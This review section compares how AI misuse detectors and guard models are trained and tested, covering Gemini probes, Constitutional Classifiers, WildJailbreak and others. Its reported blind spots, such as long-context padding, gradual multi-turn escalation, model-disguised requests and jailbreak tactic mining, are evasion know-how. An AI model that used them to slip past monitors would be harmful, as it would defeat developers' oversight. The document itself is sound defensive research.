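*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) covers Google's work on detecting actual misuse, specifically requests for help with hacking. Its experiments informed the probes Google now runs on its public services. The researchers found that a probe trained on short prompts could fail almost completely on long ones.

The reason is easiest to see with a probe that averages its score over every token. In an invented example, a 50-token harmful request sits inside 99,950 tokens of ordinary code. Each token of the request scores 4, each token of code scores −1, and an average above 0 counts as an attack. The average is

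(50 × 4 − 99,950 × 1) / 100,000 ≈ −1.0

The probe's input is almost entirely code. The design Google chose computes weighted averages over short windows, ten tokens wide by default, and takes the highest average. A window inside the request would score 4, no matter how long the rest of the prompt was.

The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. The standard probe uses attention, which gives some tokens more weight than others but still averages over the whole prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as a judge.

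| Attacks in the test | Standard probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests, curated by experts | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests inserted into long code | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Synthetic conversations that turn harmful | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Experts' requests with known jailbreaks added | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Experts' requests disguised by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

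The design change fixed the length problem without new attack data. Training the standard probe on long prompts also fixed it, cutting the miss rate to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive. A developer who blamed the 87.9% miss rate on unrealistic attacks would have misdiagnosed the problem.

Other shifts were harder. The chosen probe missed a quarter of the test conversations that gradually turn harmful, even though it had trained on synthetic conversations of that kind. It did worst on the requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised. The researchers automatically checked that the model's response to each of these was harmful, to guard against rewrites that had lost their harmful intent. They don't mention using a special version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If they used the ordinary, safety-tuned one, then a safety-tuned model made expert attacks much harder to detect. It was rewriting the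 experts' requests, so this doesn't show that it could have invented them, but it counts against the idea that such models can write only obvious attacks.

None of the figures in the table measures recall on real misuse. Experts curated the attacks, or a model generated or altered them, while the study's production traffic supplied only harmless examples. A probe trained on this data could learn to tell real users from test writers instead of harmless requests from attacks. Kramár and colleagues reduced this risk by adding harmless security questions curated by experts and synthetic conversations that seem about to turn harmful but never do, so the harmless examples also included expert and machine-made material.

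The study is much more informative about false alarms. At the chosen threshold, the probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 1.2% of very long ones and 6.7% of the experts' harmless security questions.

### Synthetic traces against deployment data

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (November 2026) provide the most direct comparison of synthetic and other training data. They built probes for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. Their data are long records of agents at work, taken from the company's own synthetic red-teaming campaign, from deployment data, and from two vendors who sold them records. An automatic judge divided each record into passages and labelled each one harmful or harmless.

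They trained one set of probes on about 325,000 passages from the synthetic campaign and another on about 316,000 from all the sources. The amount of data was therefore nearly equal. They measured partial AUC, which ignores thresholds where the false positive rate is above 10%, and rescaled it to the same range as ordinary AUC. A partial AUC of p can be turned into the average recall across false positive rates from 0 to 10%:

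average recall = 0.05 + 0.95 × (2p − 1)

The table gives the converted figures.

| Probe design | Synthetic test, synthetic training | Synthetic test, mixed training | Other test data, synthetic training | Other test data, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (the chosen design) | 88% | 87% | 43% | 69% |
| Token by token | 82% | 80% | 33% | 57% |
| Attention | 72% | 65% | 29% | 45% |

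When trained only on synthetic records, the chosen design had a partial AUC of 0.937 on synthetic records but only 0.698 on the others. Training on both kinds raised the second figure to 0.836, with almost no loss on the synthetic test. A developer who had only the synthetic test would have seen no reason to train on the other data.

This is good evidence that training on synthetic attack data alone can leave a large gap. It is weaker evidence that the attacks were unrealistic, because the mixed probes had trained on the same sources that supplied the second test. As with ToxicChat, some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the sources. Training a probe on deployment data alone and testing it on the synthetic records would have helped to separate the effect of unrealistic attacks from that of unfamiliar sources. If that probe had also lost half of its recall, the change of source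 would be the likely cause, regardless of which source was more realistic.

Alfano and colleagues also do not describe where the deployment data came from or how they were selected. Of the 3,277 deployment records in the test set, 1,459 (45%) contained a harmful passage. Even allowing for differences in definition, that is far above the rate in any of the public chat logs, so these records can't be a random sample of ordinary use. They may be a selection of suspicious sessions, or some may come from people testing the model.

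A probe trained on the full mix of synthetic and deployment records still performed worse on the deployment records. With its threshold set to flag about 1% of harmless validation records, it caught 92.1% of harmful synthetic records and 72.7% of harmful deployment records. It also flagged 1.3% of harmless deployment records, compared with 0.2% of harmless synthetic ones. At a looser threshold, the gap in recall narrowed, with the probe catching 97.8% of harmful synthetic records and 92.5% of harmful deployment records.

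Smaller experiments within the synthetic campaign changed one feature of the data at a time. Replacing real tool output with output invented by a language model lowered partial AUC by 0.012, which could be due to chance. Switching the generating model between Beam and DeepSeek V4.1 made no difference in one direction and lowered partial AUC by 0.029 in the other. Both effects are much smaller than the 0.138 that the chosen design gained from adding deployment and vendor data. The model comparison did not test safety tuning, but it suggests that swapping one generator for another may achieve less than adding examples from other sources.

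The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, compared with 5.4% of the harmless records in the main test at the same threshold. Many of the test records deal with security, so they were likely to cause more false alarms than everyday programming.

A developer who can't get deployment data may recover some of the lost performance by changing what the probe reads. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, then reading the model's activations at the end of that instruction. This consistently improved detection on benchmarks not used to train the probe. Naming the real categories, malicious and benign, helped most at low false positive rates, while wording tailored to one benchmark did badly on other kinds of prompt.

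## Where working defences get their attack data

Most developers who have published how they built their detectors used attack data from several sources. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers come closest to relying on generated attacks alone. A helpful-only model wrote the training attacks for these classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

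### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for which subjects the detectors should block and which they should allow. In the published example, which covers chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of household products, and everyday tasks like making a sandwich. The harmless list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, because this detector is meant to block only content about chemical weapons.

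The helpful-only model wrote requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. A second language model removed stray refusals. The researchers then multiplied the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, varying the chatbot's standing instructions and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also added harmless data collected from outside contractors, not from users' conversations.

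They trained an input detector and an output detector on these data. The output detector updates its score with every token.

Adding generated harmless examples to the fixed pool of harmless data improved robustness by over 40%, probably because they helped the detectors learn the boundary between harmless and harmful content. For an early prototype, the helpful-only model also generated new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones, which improved the detectors. The researchers left that data out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples from the same process were too close to the forbidden subjects.

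One experiment varied safety tuning in the detector rather than the generator. The researchers trained three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku as detectors on identical data, and the base version outperformed both the safety-tuned and helpful-only versions. They suggest that safety tuning had given the model a broad definition of harm, which conflicted with the narrow one in the rules.

### Results of the first version

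Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail a helpful-only model would give.

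The prototype was also far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. A detector that blocks nearly half of all traffic will stop many attacks however it was trained. The researchers ran a better test by replaying a tenth of the participants' queries. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a safety-tuned model alone and 0.5% of the time with both detectors. An improved version did even better while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, though nobody had designed attacks against it.

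The researchers then trained detectors for chemical weapons only. With these detectors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The false positive rate was much higher, at 26%, on the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

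The 95% figure measures performance on synthetic attacks, which the researchers built automatically by combining jailbreak techniques. The held-out set used techniques that were not in the training data. But all the attempts concerned the same ten questions, and the researchers chose the detectors' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic even for attacks of this kind.

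### The 2026 successor

People eventually found universal jailbreaks for the early design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further red teaming of that design and three replacements. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

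| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detectors for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One detector that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small detector, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger detector | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

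Four of the 13 attacks on the first system were universal, and participants took 27 hours on average to find them. The second system had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system that matched an unguarded model's level of detail, but outside experts with automated tools did. The last system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. It adds about 3.5% as much computation as the first system did.

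The vulnerability counts are small, so the ranking is uncertain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If queries were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 12%. The bounty rules, the questions and the underlying models also changed between tests.

In their published account, the researchers attribute most of the improvement to the detectors' design. They kept the same basic method of generating synthetic data, but let the detectors read each answer together with the request that produced it. A design change also fixed the worst failure of Google's probes for detecting hacking requests.

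Cunningham and colleagues also tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose work was not used in training. The best version let through successful attacks in about 1.4% of these exchanges, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Many of the attempts would have failed without a detector, so this does not imply 98.6% recall. But the result shows that detectors trained largely on generated attacks can work against people trying hard to beat them.

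The probe did not improve further when trained on more than a quarter of the data. The researchers suggest that data more representative of production traffic might produce better detectors, so they evidently don't consider their synthetic data a complete substitute for such data.

Neither paper reports a detector trained on a safety-tuned model's attacks, so the success of these systems doesn't show that the helpful-only generator was necessary. The rules, the harmless examples, the augmentation and the detectors' design may all have contributed. Augmentation could be especially important because even generators that don't refuse produce attacks that lack variety, and the 2025 detectors generally improved with more kinds of transformation.

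### Real tactics with generated requests

Researchers outside the companies can take some of their attack data from public chat logs. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers did this to build WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 prompts and responses. They started with conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged. They kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, read about 200 of them and identified 35 jailbreak tactics. GPT-4 searched the rest and found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into about 5,700 distinct tactics.

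GPT-4 also wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, then rewrote each request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. After filters removed prompts that were off topic or no longer risky, 82,728 remained. A safety-tuned model therefore supplied harmful requests in bulk, but the tactics for disguising them came from real users. Because a model wrote the requests, they may not match what misusers want.

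Grouping the tactics improves coverage but makes their proportions less realistic. A prompt that hundreds of people pasted into WildChat contributes only a few tactics, and a rare tactic can appear as often as a common one. The real prompts that the researchers kept used 6.3 tactics on average, which seems to conflict with Creo and colleagues' finding that most toxic messages are as plain as ordinary ones. The difference probably arises because the researchers deliberately filtered out simple requests that a safety-trained model would refuse.

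The data was used to train chatbots rather than detectors. Adding it to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model cut the success rate of attacks from 71.0% to 1.7% on a test set made the same way as the data. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, known as "Do Anything Now" prompts, the rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. The second result is a better guide to how well the training transfers, although the chat logs may also have contained similar prompts.

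As with Constitutional Classifiers, the harmless examples were essential. WildJailbreak includes 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. A model trained only on the harmful half of the data refused 54.4% of such prompts, while one trained on both halves refused 1.6%.

### An uncensored generator with cautious instructions

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model that can read conversations and agents' records as well as single messages. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, including Lin and colleagues' Vicuna messages. They then used an uncensored version of the open model GLM-4.7-Flash to rewrite each case as a conversation, as records of a single agent at work, and as records of several agents working together. These rewritten cases make up 6,986 of the 8,482 examples.

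The generator's instructions are meant to prevent several common faults in synthetic data. Conversations should have 5 to 12 turns, and the user should not normally announce a malicious purpose. The records should not contain words such as "unsafe" unless they occur naturally, because they would reveal the label.

Pham and colleagues chose an uncensored model to avoid refusals, but they also told it to redact risky details or describe them only in general terms. A safety-tuned model would probably have withheld some of the same details. The redaction is a sensible precaution, and a guard may not need the details to recognise a dangerous action. But it means the data can be softened even though the generator was not safety-tuned.

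The resulting guard is small, with 0.6 billion parameters, and its F1 on *ATBench* rose from 9.8 to 66.4. A guard that flagged every record would score 66.7 if half the records were unsafe. The main results also include calibration (how well a guard's stated confidence matches its accuracy), but not recall or false positive rates.

The training method seems to have mattered more than any one kind of generated record. The guard's F1 on *ATBench* fell to 42.6 without the part of training that teaches it to treat different versions of a case alike. Removing the single-agent records lowered F1 to 62.4, though the guard could still learn from the multi-agent ones.

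Pham and colleagues warn that their synthetic records may simplify real agents' behaviour and may not represent deployed systems. They want to add records from deployments. Their benchmarks test whether a guard can handle unfamiliar formats and policies, not whether it catches real misusers.

### What production data added at OpenAI

OpenAI measured the value of real messages when it built its moderation service. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* compares detectors trained on three datasets and tested on the company's own traffic. The first dataset had about 90,000 public examples. The second added 69,000 curated synthetic examples, and the third also added 60,000 labelled messages from production. The scores measure how well a detector finds rare cases without false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

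| Category | Public data | With synthetic data added | With production data also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
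| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

Synthetic data helped in seven of the eight categories, but production data helped more in all except sexual content involving minors. The difference was greatest for self-harm, where the detector was almost useless until it had trained on real messages.

Safety tuning probably does not explain the gap, since the synthetic data came from GPT-3 and from templates the researchers filled in by hand. They designed some of the synthetic examples to correct particular errors, such as treating any mention of an ethnic group as hateful, so the set was not meant to replace real messages. They also added the production data last and did not test it without the synthetic data.

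The production test data came from the same source as the training data, but this is less of a problem here because the detector was meant to work on that source. A developer can reasonably want a detector fitted to its own users' habits, as long as nobody assumes it will work equally well on another company's traffic.

### Using a rough detector to find real attacks

Finding enough real attacks to label is difficult. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic, 0.09% of messages concerned self-harm, so collecting 1,000 examples would mean labelling about 1.1 million messages. The researchers instead scored a large batch with their current detector, then labelled a mix of random messages, messages with high scores and messages with uncertain scores. Of the messages selected this way, 1.85% concerned self-harm, so 1,000 examples would require labelling about 54,000.

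This method, called active learning, needs a rough detector to start with. For categories with no suitable public data, OpenAI's researchers trained the first version on text from GPT-3. Generated attacks can therefore be useful even if they make poor training data, because a detector trained on them can help people find real attacks to replace them. The detector's blind spots may persist, though, because an attack it confidently scores as harmless will turn up only in the random part of the sample.

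Unlabelled real traffic also helped. OpenAI added a penalty that discouraged its detector from representing public examples differently from 100,000 unlabelled production messages. The penalty raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281 when only the public data were labelled, but only from 0.621 to 0.632 once labelled production data were available. Fomin's similar penalty barely helped probes on datasets left out of training. One difference is that OpenAI had examples of the traffic it cared about, whereas Fomin deliberately withheld the target dataset.

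### How current guard models combine sources

Recent guard models often get each part of their data from a different generator. For *ExpGuard* (2026), a guard for specialised fields, GPT-4o wrote harmful requests based on technical terms. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older and more compliant model, wrote the harmful answers, and Gemma 3 wrote refusals. The developers created harmless requests from Wikipedia articles and added jailbreaks collected from real users.

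Feng and colleagues traced the refusal shortcut to a similar split between data sources. A detector trained on *ExpGuard*'s data could likewise learn to treat Wikipedia's subjects as harmless. The added human-written material may reduce this risk, but only if it contains both harmful and harmless examples.

The training set for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has over 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team translated examples into 15 additional languages and had several Qwen models vote on the labels of unlabelled ones. The votes reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small set of human labels. If the Qwen models share a misjudgement, the guard could still learn it, whether a person or a model wrote the attack.

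The team also found that doubling the share of safe examples made the guard more permissive about borderline cases, and used this effect to identify a third category, "controversial". On Lin and colleagues' Vicuna messages, which came from real users, the largest version of the guard had an F1 of 82.8 when controversial messages counted as safe and 68.9 when they counted as unsafe. Changing the definition of harm therefore shifted the score by about 14 points without any change to the attack data.

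Other developers rely on existing collections. *JavelinGuard* (2025) describes a training set of 120,021 examples, of which 75,250 are safe. The set combines public datasets of jailbreaks and prompt injections with synthetic prompts, with trivial duplicates removed. This approach is quick and gives broad coverage, but the detector inherits any quirks the public datasets share.

### Who can get a cooperative generator

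Developers without a helpful-only model have to choose between an uncensored model, a base model and a commercial service. With a commercial service, the model's own refusals may not be the main obstacle.

*Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, got some of its training data from GPT-5. Its developers noticed that the attacks in one test set were phrased as commands, while most of their training data consisted of statements, so they used GPT-5, through Microsoft's Azure service, to write prompts phrased as commands. In one category, they kept 272 examples and discarded only 12 refusals. In another case, the service's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests.

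The developers fell back on a program that builds Polish sentences by combining lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts. The program never refuses and costs almost nothing to run. But its sentences share the same structure, so a detector may learn to recognise the template instead of the harmful content. To limit this risk, the developers kept synthetic prompts to 4.9% of the training data.

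Telling a model to act uncensored is not a reliable substitute for using an uncensored one. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) gives examples of harmless prompts from a generator that was told to act uncensored and write unsafe ones. One asked for a research paper on green energy. Labels therefore have to be based on what the generator wrote rather than what it was told to write.

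### User logs and privacy

User logs are the most direct evidence of what people who misuse a model write, but they contain private conversations. OpenAI's researchers masked personal information before selecting messages to label. They could not share their production test set for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat their comparison.

Anthropic's published approach uses logs more sparingly, mainly to measure refusals. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system in "shadow" mode for a month, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. This gives a realistic estimate of how often a detector would interrupt users. It can't measure recall, because attacks the detector misses stay hidden among the harmless messages unless somebody looks for them another way.

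A smaller developer may have no logs before launch. It could start with generated attacks and then collect real ones by active learning, as OpenAI did, if users have agreed to this use of their messages. For very rare harms, though, even a large company might wait a long time for enough examples.

### What red teamers cost

Human red teamers avoid the privacy problem because they know researchers will study what they write, but they are expensive compared with a generator. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty programme, or about $840 for each of the 113 reports, not counting staff time and computing. The fees for all of Zhang and colleagues' generated texts came to roughly $120.

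The reports are also much more informative than a typical generated prompt, since skilled people searched for the defence's weaknesses. But these people's incentives influence what they find. Sharma and colleagues say that the most successful participants mainly exploited the automatic grading and did not get past the detectors. A real attacker has no grader to satisfy and needs instructions that work.

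The programme also differed from real misuse in that participants knew how the system worked, received feedback on which answers had passed, and attacked a fixed list of questions. These conditions help stress-test a defence, but the resulting attacks are a poor guide to how often real misusers try each method.

### Whether to publish the data

Publishing attack data lets other developers train and check their own defences. The WildJailbreak paper argues that a shortage of public safety data has held back work on open models. Its dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals instead of answers, which limits the danger of publishing it. That makes it suitable for teaching a chatbot to refuse but much less useful for training an output detector, which needs examples of harmful answers.

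Pham and colleagues plan to release their data but recommend warnings and, where necessary, access controls. They note that attackers could study a published guard to learn its decision boundaries. *Baszta* keeps its synthetic prompts in restricted storage, even though they contain no working instructions. Sharma and colleagues published the rules for chemical weapons but for security reasons withheld some details of their method.

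Anthropic keeps its generated attacks secret, which makes the claim about generators harder to test. Outside researchers can't compare those attacks with ones from a safety-tuned model, or with the real misuse that the company has seen. Anthropic could run that comparison privately and publish only the detectors' recall and false positive rates, which would reveal far less than publishing the attacks.
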